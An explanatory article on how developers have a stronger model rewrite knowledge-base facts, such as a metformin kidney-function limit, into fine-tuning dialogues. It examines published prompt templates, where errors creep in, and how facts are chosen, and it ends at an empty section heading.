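# Using a stronger model to turn structured knowledge into fine-tuning dialogues

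## What does it mean to make training dialogues from a knowledge base?

Training dialogues made from a knowledge base are conversations that one language model writes from stored facts so that another model can learn from them. A developer might want a small model that answers questions about medicines, tax rules or a firm's own products. The facts are often already in a database, but the database has no examples of how to answer a customer well. So the developer gives the facts to a stronger model, the *teacher*, and asks it to write questions, answers and conversations that state them. The developer then trains the small model, the *student*, on this text.

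The training step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The student has already learned to write from a huge body of text. SFT trains it further to predict the answer supplied with each prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A *knowledge base* is any collection of facts in a fixed format, such as a table, a graph or a list of question-answer pairs. The smallest unit in many of them is the *triple*, a single fact split into subject, relation and object. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to reason over such facts, gives the example (Seattle Mariners, mascot, Mariner Moose). Many triples joined together make a *knowledge graph*, with entities as nodes and relations as links. A program can follow the links to answer questions that no single triple answers. For example, it can combine (American League West, teams, Seattle Mariners) with the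 mascot triple to find the mascot of a team in the American League West.

The *source record* is the entry from which the teacher writes a dialogue. It may be one triple or a long entry with a dozen fields. Some developers have the teacher turn the record into a plain question and answer, called the *seed pair*, before asking for a conversation.

### One fact in three forms

Take metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. A medical knowledge base might hold this triple:

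(metformin, contraindicated when, eGFR below 30 mL/min/1.73 m²)

"Contraindicated" means doctors should not give the drug in that situation. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys filter the blood, and lower is worse. Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2025), a current US drug label, has the same limit as the record. The danger is lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill. The label also has two rules that the triple leaves out. Starting the drug is not recommended at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and if a patient already taking it drops below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk.

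The seed pair consists of the question "When is metformin contraindicated?" and the answer "When the patient's eGFR is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m²."

A teacher could turn that into a dialogue like this. A woman says that she has just learned she has type 2 diabetes, that a friend takes metformin for it, and that her last blood test gave an eGFR of 26. She asks whether she could take it too. The assistant answers that metformin is not suitable for her because doctors do not give it when the eGFR is below 30. It adds that the drug could cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid, and suggests that she ask her doctor about other treatments. She asks whether half a dose would be all right, and the assistant says no, because the limit applies at any dose.

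Very little of this dialogue comes from the record. The woman, the friend and the figure of 26 are harmless scene-setting. The sentence about lactic acid and the remark about the dose are *added claims*, meaning factual statements in the dialogue that the source record does not contain. Both happen to be right, since the label warns of lactic acidosis and makes no exception for small doses, but nobody could tell that from the triple. The limit of 30 is *faithful*, meaning that it agrees with the source record, though a faithful statement can still be false if the record is wrong.

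### What the training rewards

During SFT the student reads the prompt and tries to predict the teacher's answer. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, use the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. In simple notation it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the prompt (the woman's question), *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and θ is the student's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The term inside the logarithm is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the teacher's next token is "30". If the student assigns it a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the student assigns it 0.01, the token adds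 about 4.6, and training adjusts the parameters to make "30" more likely.

The loss rewards the student for matching the teacher's text, whether or not what it says about kidneys is true. If the teacher had written "45", the same formula would have pushed the student just as strongly towards "45". Only experiments can show how much students pick up their teachers' errors, since a single error among thousands of dialogues may have no noticeable effect.

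Fine-tuning on these dialogues also tends to lose the teacher's uncertainty. Lambert and Luccioni call this kind of training synthetic SFT and compare it with an older kind, in which the student receives the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens (the 100 most likely, in their setup). If the teacher gave "30" a probability of 60% and "45" a probability of 40%, the older kind would pass that uncertainty on to the student. In synthetic SFT, the student receives only the token the teacher wrote (a "hard label"), and each dialogue presents it as settled. The student can learn the uncertainty only if the teacher writes up the same fact many times and the answers vary.

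### Why developers do it

A student model trained on triples learns to write triples, so someone has to design a way to convert them into dialogues, even though training on them directly would be simpler. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* that medical knowledge graphs have rich content and little noise, but contain neither question-answer pairs nor plain text.

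Experts could write the conversations, but this is expensive. In medicine, it means paying doctors to invent patients and write replies to them, thousands of times. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) attribute the cost of such work to the creativity needed to come up with new tasks and the expertise needed to write the solutions. They add that people asked to write training tasks mostly produce popular ones, so even an expensive collection can be narrow.

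Letting the teacher model write medical dialogues from memory takes less work than supplying it with facts, but it will invent some of the facts it includes. Bao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DISC-MedLLM*, a Chinese model for medical consultations, call it dangerous to rely solely on a model's own knowledge in healthcare, because models hallucinate. They took their facts from a knowledge graph and from real consultations with doctors, and described ChatGPT's job as "to rewrite rather than generate".

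### Generating and rewriting

Making training dialogues from a knowledge base means *rewriting* its records as dialogues, with the facts coming from the record and the wording from the teacher model. The main distinction in the field is between this and *generating*, where the teacher also supplies the facts and the developer supplies at most a topic. The practical advantage of rewriting is that a checker can compare the dialogue with the record.

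People who make text for pretraining, the first and much larger stage of training, draw the same distinction. *BeyondWeb* (2025) uses the term "generator-driven" for data that draws on the writing model's own knowledge, and says that such data carries the model's biases, gaps in coverage and hallucinations. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) contrasts textbook-style material written from scratch with rephrased web pages, some of them turned into conversational questions and answers. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) classes the rewriting of an existing corpus as "transformation-based" synthesis. Rewriting is now done on an industrial scale, and the experiments in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) led to FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens of rephrased text.

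The metformin triple, though, gives the rewriting model fewer than ten words to work with, compared with hundreds from a web page. The model has to supply nearly everything else in the conversation, so rewriting from a knowledge base nearly always involves generating some new content. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that ChatGPT "supplements and elaborates on non-essential information". Their example is extra detail about the causes of a condition, which a patient may well consider essential.

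*CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (2024) relies more on generation. Its database covers 9,604 diseases, each with a name, an overview, symptoms and treatment, and GPT-4 wrote five patient cases for each disease, about 48,000 in all. The prompt asks for the patient's age and sex, and for two to four symptoms that the patient reveals only when a doctor asks. The database has no field for age or sex, so if a disease's overview doesn't say who gets it, GPT-4 has to generate these details without guidance from the overview.

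### History

The idea of training one network on another's output is older than chatbots. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) tested knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's probabilities ("soft targets") as well as, or instead of, ordinary labels. A speech model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy on test data with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets from a model that had seen the full data. A model trained on all the data reached 58.9%. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) extended the method from single predictions to whole sentences. They trained a large translation model (the teacher), had it translate the training sentences, and trained a small model (the student) on those translations with the ordinary loss. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and translated nearly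 as well. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the method in two steps, in which the teacher writes the targets and the student trains on them. The same method is used for dialogues today, with records in place of the sentences to be translated.

Self-Instruct, at the end of 2022, used no source texts. GPT-3 started from 175 tasks written by people and produced some 52,000 instructions with answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues then trained GPT-3 itself on them, so the same model was both teacher and student. It became far better at following instructions, although only 58% of the generated answers in a sample of 200 were correct. That rate was too low for medical use, and in 2023 medical developers began to ground the teacher's output in a database. One early set was GenMedGPT-5k, which *MindMap* (2023) describes as 5,000 dialogues between patients and GPT-3.5, grounded on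 a disease database and covering diagnosis, symptoms, treatments and tests. In *HuaTuo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled entries from CMeKG, a Chinese medical knowledge graph, and used OpenAI's service to write questions and answers from them. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the resulting 8,000 or so items. The model was later renamed BenTsao.

### Where errors get in

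An error can enter the training text at four points.

1. The record can be wrong. Sometimes it was right once. Pharmacist's Letter's *Use Metformin in STABLE Kidney Disease* has the older American rule, which ruled the drug out at a blood creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more in men and 1.4 in women. In April 2016 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), told manufacturers to switch to eGFR, which takes account of things like age and sex as well as creatinine. A knowledge base that nobody has updated since 2015 would still hold the old limits. Other records were never right. The HuaTuo paper prints the CMeKG entry for metformin, which classes the drug both as a biguanide, correctly, and as a treatment for tuberculosis. Among its ingredients are rifampicin and isoniazid, two tuberculosis drugs. Somebody seems to have merged two products. A perfectly faithful dialogue from that entry would tell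 people with diabetes that their tablets contain tuberculosis medicine.

2. The choice and combination of facts can mislead even when each fact is true. The metformin triple has the limit of 30 and nothing about the range from 30 to 45. A student that trains on many dialogues about the limit, and none about the range above it, may tell a new patient with an eGFR of 35 to go ahead. Joining facts carries its own risk. Metformin treats type 2 diabetes, and untreated type 2 diabetes can damage the kidneys. A dialogue that runs those two facts together can leave the impression that metformin is a kidney medicine.

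3. The rewriting can change the fact. "Below 30" becomes "30 or below", or "contraindicated" softens into "use with care". The number can also drop out, leaving the claim that people with kidney disease cannot take metformin. That claim is false: the FDA's review found the drug safe in patients with mildly reduced kidney function and in some with moderately reduced function. The HuaTuo paper happens to contain a real slip of this kind. In the English version printed beside the Chinese metformin entry, rifampicin has turned into isoniazid and isoniazid into pyrazinamide, every time they occur. Whoever or whatever made the translation, it reads smoothly, and an English reader would have no reason to suspect it.

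4. The teacher can add something false. In the metformin dialogue, it might have told the woman that half a dose would be fine. Comparison with the record would not settle the matter, because the record has nothing about doses. Published examples can be hard to judge for the same reason. HuaTuo's sample answer on migraine recommends acupuncture, massage and "pulse discharge therapy", and the paper prints it without the record behind it, so a reader cannot tell which of these came from CMeKG and which from the model.

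Giving the teacher the facts does not remove the problem. For KG-TRACES, Wu and colleagues gave a large model each question, its correct answer and possibly useful paths through the knowledge graph, then asked it to write out the reasoning and label each step as taken from the graph or inferred. When people checked 150 of the results, the reasoning was logically sound and factually correct in 86% of the samples from one set of questions and 83% from the other. About one in six was therefore flawed, even though the prompt included the correct answer. Those percentages do not separate facts that the model garbled from facts that it added, and the two need different checks. Comparing the dialogue with the record is enough to reveal a garbled limit, but an added claim about half doses has to be checked against the drug label or by a pharmacist.

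## How do the prompts turn a record into a dialogue?

When a teacher adds claims to a dialogue, its prompt often allows them. Developers write the prompt once, as a *template* with an empty slot. A program pastes each record into the slot and sends the result to the teacher, so one loose phrase in the template can affect every dialogue in the dataset.

The DISC-MedLLM templates date from 2023, and their teacher model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date. They are still worth reading closely because Bao and colleagues printed them in full, in Chinese, and also explained the model's job in a way that doesn't match the prompts.

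### From a disease record to a consultation

Most of DISC-MedLLM's training data, some 420,000 samples, came from real exchanges between patients and doctors on medical forums rather than from a knowledge base. GPT-3.5 rewrote them using a template with instructions to leave the patient's words alone, make the doctor's replies gentler and fuller, and remove anything an AI cannot do, such as looking at a scan or booking an appointment. Another 50,000 samples came from CMeKG, the Chinese knowledge graph that HuaTuo also used. For a last round of training, Bao and colleagues picked about 2,000 more consultations. GPT-4 rewrote several of them, people revised the results by hand, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the rest using these as examples.

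The 50,000 graph samples needed two prompts, which can be called the extraction prompt and the dialogue prompt.

The extraction prompt contains the graph's information on one disease. GPT-3.5 uses it to write between one and eight seed pairs, with more for fuller records, and must reply only in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. Each pair has an "instruction", which is a question or command of one or two sentences, and a piece of "knowledge", which is a statement that answers it. For variety, the instructions should be complex and avoid repeating verbs. The knowledge must come only from the supplied record. It should also provide "additional information", which probably means information the question lacks, but a model could take the phrase as permission to add information from outside the record.

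The dialogue prompt includes the seed pairs but not the original record. For each pair, GPT-3.5 invents a questioner, who may be a patient, a relative, a doctor or another professional. It rewords the instruction as a question of one to three sentences that makes sense on its own. It then answers as an AI doctor in three to eight sentences, in a friendly and patient tone, with as much detail as possible and extra information and advice. The answer should be based on the pair's knowledge, but GPT-3.5 may also draw on other pairs in the same batch, and if the knowledge is long, it may choose the parts it considers important. It should also use its own knowledge.

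If the metformin triple went through both prompts, the extraction prompt would produce something like the seed pair in the previous section, and one sentence of the answer would cover everything in that pair. The dialogue prompt requires at least two more sentences and allows seven. If no other pair in the batch is relevant, GPT-3.5 can only repeat itself or add information it learned in training.

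Bao and colleagues write that they "do not rely on the LLM to generate any medical knowledge". This is true of the extraction prompt but not of the dialogue prompt, which explicitly allows the model to use its own knowledge and sets a minimum length that is hard to reach without it. Perhaps they counted only the fact from the graph as knowledge and considered everything around it padding, but advice to a patient is medical content wherever it appears in the answer.

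The finished dialogue is hard to check because it has only two fields, one for the user and one for the doctor, and neither shows where a sentence came from. A checker who compares an answer only with its own seed pair will flag facts that GPT-3.5 was allowed to take from a neighbouring pair. Comparing the answer with the whole disease record fixes that, but it leaves the claims that GPT-3.5 supplied from memory. The prompt allowed those claims too, so somebody has to find out whether each one is true. Omissions are just as hard to judge, because GPT-3.5 may have left out a condition by mistake or because the prompt told it to drop unimportant ones.

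### One question at a time

DISC-MedLLM's graph dialogues stop after a single answer. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ProKG-Dial*, built longer ones, also from CMeKG, by leading the teacher through the graph one entity at a time. Their method has six steps:

1. A program divides the graph into clusters of closely connected entities. It merges neighbouring entities whose numerical summaries are similar, then moves entities between clusters for as long as that makes the clusters more tightly knit.
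2. Within a cluster, the program picks a starting entity, weights its relations by importance and follows the heaviest one to the next entity.
3. One model, the question generator, sees the conversation so far and the path to the new entity, and writes the next question.
4. Another model, the answer generator, sees the same conversation and the entity that answers the question, and writes the reply.
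5. The program adds both to the conversation, prunes redundant paths, moves to the new entity and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.
6. At the end, the program removes dialogues that are too similar to others, either in meaning or in the triples behind them. For triples, the measure is the number two dialogues share divided by the number that appear in either. Two dialogues with six triples each, four of them shared, score 4/8, or 0.5.

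The result was 7,200 dialogues with an average of 8.2 turns and 131 tokens, or about 16 tokens a turn. The turns are short because the prompt limits each question or answer to 30 characters. This leaves the teacher little room to add anything, which is an improvement on requiring at least three sentences. Thirty characters are enough for a decent sentence in Chinese, but in English "eGFR below 30 mL/min/1.73 m²" already takes up 28, so the teacher would have to drop the unit to fit the drug's name.

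Splitting the work between two models introduces a new kind of error, in which the answer generator reproduces its entity correctly but the question makes the answer false. For example, the question generator might misread "contraindicated when" and ask when a patient should take a lower dose of metformin. The answer generator then replies with its entity, "eGFR below 30". The exchange now implies that people with failing kidneys should take a smaller dose, when they should not take it at all. A checker has to read the question and answer together to catch this.

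The facts in the answers are less reliable than the design suggests. The algorithm lets an answer come from "domain knowledge or graph", so the teacher can again answer from memory. Both filters check only for duplicates, not whether an answer matches the graph, though Liang and colleagues call their filtering rigorous. Matching the graph would not guarantee accuracy either, since its metformin entry, as printed in the HuaTuo paper, lists two tuberculosis drugs as ingredients.

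### Keeping the pair and adding an explanation

A more cautious approach is to leave the question and answer unchanged. *Knowledge Graph Finetuning Enhances Knowledge Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from medical exam questions that already have a *gold label*, the answer recorded as correct in the source data. The teacher, ChatGPT, writes only an explanation. The method, called KG-SFT, has three components.

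The Extractor finds the medical terms in the question, the options and the answer, and looks them up in a knowledge graph such as UMLS, a large collection of biomedical terms and their relations. It ranks the neighbouring triples by how well their words match the question and keeps the top 20. It also collects chains of triples that connect the question's terms to each other, the options' terms to each other, and the question's terms to the answer's.

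The Generator then decides which of these facts to show ChatGPT. It gives each entity two scores, using an algorithm designed for ranking web pages:

$$h(e_i) = \sum_{e_j \in O(e_i)} a(e_j), \qquad a(e_i) = \sum_{e_j \in I(e_i)} h(e_j)$$

Here *O*(*e*ᵢ) is the set of entities that *e*ᵢ points to, and *I*(*e*ᵢ) is the set of entities that point to it. The "hub" score *h* is high for an entity that points to important entities, and the "authority" score *a* is high for one that good hubs point to. The program updates the scores in turn, starting with higher values for entities that appear in the question or answer, and then averages the two. The ten best-scoring pieces of the graph go into the prompt. ChatGPT, in the role of an experienced medical expert, must write a logical and fluent explanation based on them without mentioning graphs or triples, but the prompt has no rule against using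 outside knowledge.

Finally, the Detector splits the explanation into sentences and pairs each with relevant triples, five at a time. A smaller model trained to recognise contradictions marks any sentence that conflicts with its triples for deletion. If more than 30% of the sentences conflict, ChatGPT gets the explanation back with those sentences marked and writes a new one.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which is not a typical symptom of cancer, weight gain or persistent fever. One of the explanation's four sentences attributes weight loss to the energy that cancer cells consume, although the graph drawn beside it has no entry for energy. A check for contradictions misses this added claim because no triple contradicts it. The Detector does flag the sentence that links weight gain only with appetite, based on a triple that lists appetite as a possible cause of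 weight gain, which looks more like support than conflict. Since one flagged sentence in four is 25%, below the limit for a rewrite, the program would delete that sentence. The explanation would then conclude "Therefore, the correct answer is A" without its main reason.

The example's description of the Extractor also mistakenly gives persistent fever as the correct answer, while the diagram has the right one, weight gain. In real data, a mistake like this would make the Extractor search for chains that lead to the wrong answer, and ChatGPT would have to defend that answer.

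The same danger exists wherever the prompt contains the answer. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, used Llama 3.1 70B to write about 420,000 explanations, just under half for exam questions and most of the rest for questions based on abstracts of medical papers. Their prompts included the gold label and required the explanation to end with it. For one set of exam questions, they had the model try again until it did. This stops the teacher from contradicting the source, but if the label is wrong, the teacher writes a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

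One of their templates uses PolyMed, a resource of knowledge graphs and diagnostic cases. The teacher turns a patient's details into a question and writes the diagnosis "based on your medical knowledge and the ground truth". This lets the teacher use its own medical knowledge, as the DISC-MedLLM prompt did two years earlier. The teacher must also analyse the symptoms before naming the disease, so the text reads as though someone had reasoned their way to the diagnosis, even though the prompt supplied it.

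### The parts of a template

Changing the prompt can make a large difference to test scores. In the pretraining experiments of *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the same model rewrote the same web pages under different prompts, and other models were trained on the results. Their average test score was 11.8 with a prompt for textbook-style passages and 15.3 with one for maths problems, compared with 13.8 for a strong set of ordinary web text. These scores come from pretraining, not fine-tuning, and they reflect the kind of text as much as the phrasing of the prompt.

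Most templates begin with the *role*. Telling the teacher that it is a doctor helps it sound like one, but probably also encourages it to add information that isn't in the record, since a doctor answers from everything they know. ProKG-Dial instead tells the teacher that it is an expert in language processing, which suits a rewriting job better. None of these papers compares different roles, though.

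The *source block* is the slot that holds the facts. Too few facts can mislead, as when the metformin triple omits the range from 30 to 45, while too many give the teacher more to mix up. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) had models turn sets of triples into text and other models judge the results. GPT-5 mini's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.7 with one triple to 11.3 with five according to one judge, and from 1.5 to 3.4 according to the other. Asking for several outputs at once seems to help with variety. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that twenty samples per prompt were more diverse than one per prompt and trained better classifiers. That supports DISC-MedLLM's request for up to eight pairs at a time, at least for writing the questions.

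*Limits on content* have the clearest evidence behind them. *OMNIA* (2026), a method for filling gaps in knowledge graphs, used a model to turn 500 candidate triples into sentences. Some triples were false, but the sentences had to preserve them all exactly because a later step would test them. A prompt that only requested a sentence gave 462 correct results. A longer prompt, which told the model to transform each triple "as is", whether or not it was valid, and to avoid negative constructions, gave 500.

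The longer prompt's wording suggests that in those 38 failures the model was correcting facts it took to be false. That habit could help or harm dialogue data. Under the strict wording, a teacher would repeat a record's mistaken claim that metformin tablets contain rifampicin. Under the loose wording, it might correct the mistake without saying so, but it might also change a correct but surprising fact. It would be better for the teacher to report a suspicious record than to do either. Single sentences are also much easier to control than conversations, so a dialogue prompt is unlikely to score 500 out of 500.

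DISC-MedLLM's minimum *length* encourages padding, while ProKG-Dial's maximum squeezes out units and conditions. Instructions about *tone* can also affect content. The DISC-MedLLM sentence that asks for a gentle, patient manner also asks for more useful information and advice, and a gentle tone could turn "contraindicated" into "use with care". Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues err in the other direction when they tell the teacher not to give "false or uncertain information", because a model that can't make itself correct on request can still easily drop a "probably".

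A fixed *output format* such as JSON makes thousands of dialogues easy to process, and there has been some worry that it makes them worse. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, compared three sets of prompts. They had refined one set over more than two hours, one of them wrote another in under ten minutes, and a third set demanded JSON. Three teacher models wrote or improved training examples with each set, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on the results. Their measure is how much of the gap between the untrained Llama and Meta's own fine-tuned version the student closed. The refined prompts beat the quick ones by 3.97 percentage points and the JSON ones by 4.45. Averaging their published figures by subject shows where the loss occurred:

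| Subject of the training data | Refined prompts | Ten-minute prompts | JSON prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.4% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Code | 27.9% | 19.9% | 15.2% |
| Following instructions | 7.7% | 7.2% | 7.6% |

Nearly all the harm from using JSON was in code. It made almost no difference to instruction following, the subject closest to dialogue. A different person wrote the JSON prompts, so their wording may explain some of the gap. On this evidence, a developer making dialogues has little reason to avoid JSON, though the teacher models were all from 2024.

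Repetitive outputs may be a bigger problem than JSON. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* describes "template collapse", in which a model follows its instructions so consistently that its outputs all look alike. Asked to write maths problems with solutions, Qwen 3 included both parts every time in a sample of 1,000, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68%. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem". Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better, possibly because the text was more varied, though SmolLM2's special training in rewriting could also explain the result. A developer of medical dialogues could hardly accept a third of the answers being incomplete for the sake of variety.

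*Few-shot examples* are finished samples placed in the prompt for the teacher to imitate. They can convey a style that is hard to describe, but they can also make every dialogue resemble the examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put three examples after each of their prompts. Bao and colleagues say that they used few-shot prompting for the graph samples, but the printed prompts contain no examples, so readers can't tell what GPT-3.5 was given to imitate.

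### A stricter template for metformin

Two recent papers on the reverse task, extracting triples from conversations, have rules worth borrowing. In *SKG-Eval* (2026), the model must infer nothing that the text does not state, and must preserve negations, numbers and terms of comparison. In *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026), every triple keeps a reference to the turn it came from, so that later steps can trace it. Adapted for writing dialogues, with a way to report bad records, they might give this template:

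> You are an editor preparing training data. Write one question and one answer from the fact below.
>
> F1: metformin | contraindicated when | eGFR below 30 mL/min/1.73 m²
>
> 1. Every medical statement in the answer must come from F1. Do not add causes, risks, doses, other treatments or advice, even if they are correct.
> 2. Keep the drug's name, the number, the unit and the word "below". Do not soften "contraindicated".
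> 3. You may invent the person asking and their eGFR, which must be below 30, and apply F1 to that figure. Invent nothing else about their health.
> 4. Use no more sentences than the answer needs.
> 5. If F1 looks wrong or unclear, write QUERY and the reason instead of a dialogue.
> 6. After each sentence of the answer, name the fact that supports it.

A program would remove the rule 6 labels before training. Rule 3 has to allow one inference, because a complete ban would stop the teacher from telling a patient with an eGFR of 26 that the limit applies to her. It also keeps the invented figure below 30, because F1 alone could mislead a patient with an eGFR of 30 to 45.

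This template is a sketch, and a teacher model may break any of its rules. It may even attach "F1" to a sentence it added itself, so someone still has to compare the answer with the record. But the template forbids added claims, so a checker can reject one without finding out whether it is true, which was impossible under the DISC-MedLLM prompt.

These rules make the conversation worse. The woman in the earlier example would learn only that metformin is contraindicated for her because her eGFR is below 30, and would hear nothing about lactic acid or other treatments. Thousands of such replies would look very much alike and could teach the student model to be curt. Developers could vary the question while keeping the rules for the answer fixed. *SPA* (2026), a method for teaching models new facts, rotates seven templates that people wrote based on research into how humans learn. It argues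 that at large scale this can beat more elaborate methods in which a model devises its own strategies.

A developer could restore some of the lost content by adding it to the source block, with the label's warning about lactic acidosis as F2 and its rules for an eGFR between 30 and 45 as F3 and F4. This would shift work from checking dialogues to preparing records, which is probably worthwhile because correcting one record improves every dialogue written from it. The answer about half a dose is harder to restore, though it may be the most useful thing the assistant tells her. The label simply makes no exception for small doses, so no field in the record would mention them. Either a pharmacist writes the fact into the record, or the teacher adds it to the dialogue and a pharmacist checks it afterwards.

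## How are facts chosen and questions varied?

Strict rules for answers, like those in the metformin template, can easily produce a dataset full of near-copies. Developers therefore have to plan for variety in both coverage (which facts get into the dialogues) and phrasing (how people ask about each fact and how the assistant states it). Varying only the phrasing could produce a thousand questions about metformin's kidney limit that all teach one fact, while varying only the coverage could produce the same stock question about ten thousand drugs.

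### Testing what the student already knows

*GraphGen* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests the student first and concentrates on facts it hasn't learned. Writing a dialogue from every record would cover the whole knowledge base, but many of those dialogues would teach facts the student has already learned.

To build the knowledge graph, a program cuts ordinary text into passages, and the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, lists the entities and relations in each passage and briefly describes each one. When the same entity or relation appears in several passages, the program combines its descriptions. A developer who already has a knowledge graph can skip this step.

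The test of the student rests on the idea of calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the *N* answers are sorted into groups *B*ₘ by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's accuracy and its average confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a student answers ten yes/no questions about drugs. It is 90% confident about six and gets three of those right, a gap of 0.4. It is 60% confident about the other four and gets two right, a gap of 0.1. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

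ECE describes a batch of answers, so it is of little use for judging a single fact. Chen and colleagues say that they compute it for each triple, but their formula is a different one. They assume that every statement in the graph is true, which lets them simply measure how much probability the student gives to the right answer. The teacher writes *n* rewordings of the fact (*R*ⱼ) and *n* negated versions (¬*R*ⱼ), and the student has to answer yes or no to each. The "comprehension loss" is

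$$\text{Loss} = -\frac{1}{2n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(\text{yes} \mid R_j) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(\text{no} \mid \neg R_j)\right)$$

The metformin limit, for example, might have two rewordings and two negations. If the student gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the rewordings, and "no" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 on the negations, the loss is about 0.51. A student that gave every correct answer a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 0.05. The negations catch a student that answers "yes" to everything. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 all four times, its loss would be 0.05 on the rewordings alone but 1.52 overall.

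The program then picks a relation and adds neighbouring ones. By default it follows links up to two steps in each direction and stops at 256 tokens of description. From this small piece of the graph, the teacher writes one of three kinds of question:

- A single-fact question, such as "When is metformin contraindicated?"
- A combined question, for which the teacher first writes several related facts up as a passage and then writes a question to fit. "How does kidney function affect treatment with metformin?" would bring in the range from 30 to 45 that the lone triple leaves out.
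- A multi-step question, such as "Below what eGFR should doctors avoid the biguanide used for type 2 diabetes?" The student has to work out that the drug is metformin before it can find the limit.

GraphGen's data beat the data from five other methods in the paper's tests, but it is hard to tell how much the selection contributed. The student already had a low loss on the vast majority of facts, and training on only the highest-loss data, less than 5% of the total, kept much of the performance. The 30% of data with the highest loss also trained a better student than the 30% with the lowest. A random 30% would be a more useful comparison, since nobody would deliberately choose the facts a student knows best. When the program added neighbours, preferring high-loss, low-loss or random relations made almost no difference.

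Assuming that the graph is true also means that errors in it can be prioritized for training. If a record lists rifampicin as an ingredient of metformin tablets and the student rightly denies it, the student gets a high loss and the false record is among the first chosen. The more the student knows, the larger the share of its apparent gaps that are really mistakes in the records. A developer could have someone check the highest-loss records before the teacher writes anything.

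### Common facts and rare ones

*LinkQA* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) chooses facts by walking through a graph, without testing the student. A model extracted the graph's 10 million "knowledge points", such as concepts, theorems and methods, from existing questions and answers. Two points are linked if the same question tests both, and the link's weight is the number of such questions. Each walk visits one to three linked points. The program picks an existing question for each point, and DeepSeek-R1 combines them into a new question.

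A coverage walk chooses its starting point and each next neighbour with equal probability. A popularity walk starts more often at points that many questions test, and is more likely to follow heavily weighted links. Suppose metformin shares 90 questions with type 2 diabetes, 9 with lactic acidosis and 1 with vitamin B12 deficiency, a side effect of long-term use. From metformin, a popularity walk moves to vitamin B12 deficiency 1% of the time, and a coverage walk does so 33% of the time. Zhang and colleagues mixed the two kinds in equal parts. If equal numbers of each pass through metformin, 17% of the walks continue to vitamin B12 deficiency and 62% to diabetes.

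They also controlled difficulty. Few of their source questions were hard, so they drew 75% of the sample from the hardest three of five difficulty levels. The result was 50 billion tokens of questions and answers, which they used to continue pretraining a model.

Popularity here is measured among people who write questions, many of them presumably for exams. A developer with a working product can use real demand instead. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) sampled from 13 million searches made in one week on Autotrader, a British site for buying cars. Each search was a set of filters, such as make, price limit and mileage. Sampling in proportion to demand would have filled the dataset with a few common searches, so they flattened the frequencies with a power function. With a square root, for example, a search 10,000 times as common as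 another appears only 100 times as often. For medical advice, demand is a poor guide on its own, since few people ask about rare interactions that could be fatal.

Developers without a graph can group facts by meaning. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) has a model extract entities with descriptions from a set of documents, then turns each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A program sorts these into clusters, and into small groups of close neighbours within each cluster. It gives the teacher every small group once, so that nothing is left out, and then pairs of groups, some from the same cluster and some from different clusters. The benefit was greatest for the most mixed collection of documents, where related facts were presumably furthest apart.

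Asking the teacher for more questions does not reliably improve coverage. *MeMo* (2026), which turned texts into roughly 600,000 to 1.6 million question-answer pairs, found that extra passes over a text did not consistently pick up facts that the first pass had missed. Showing the teacher its existing pairs and asking it to fill the gaps worked little better. Starting from a knowledge base has an advantage here, because a program can list the records that have no dialogue yet.

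### Why one wording is not enough

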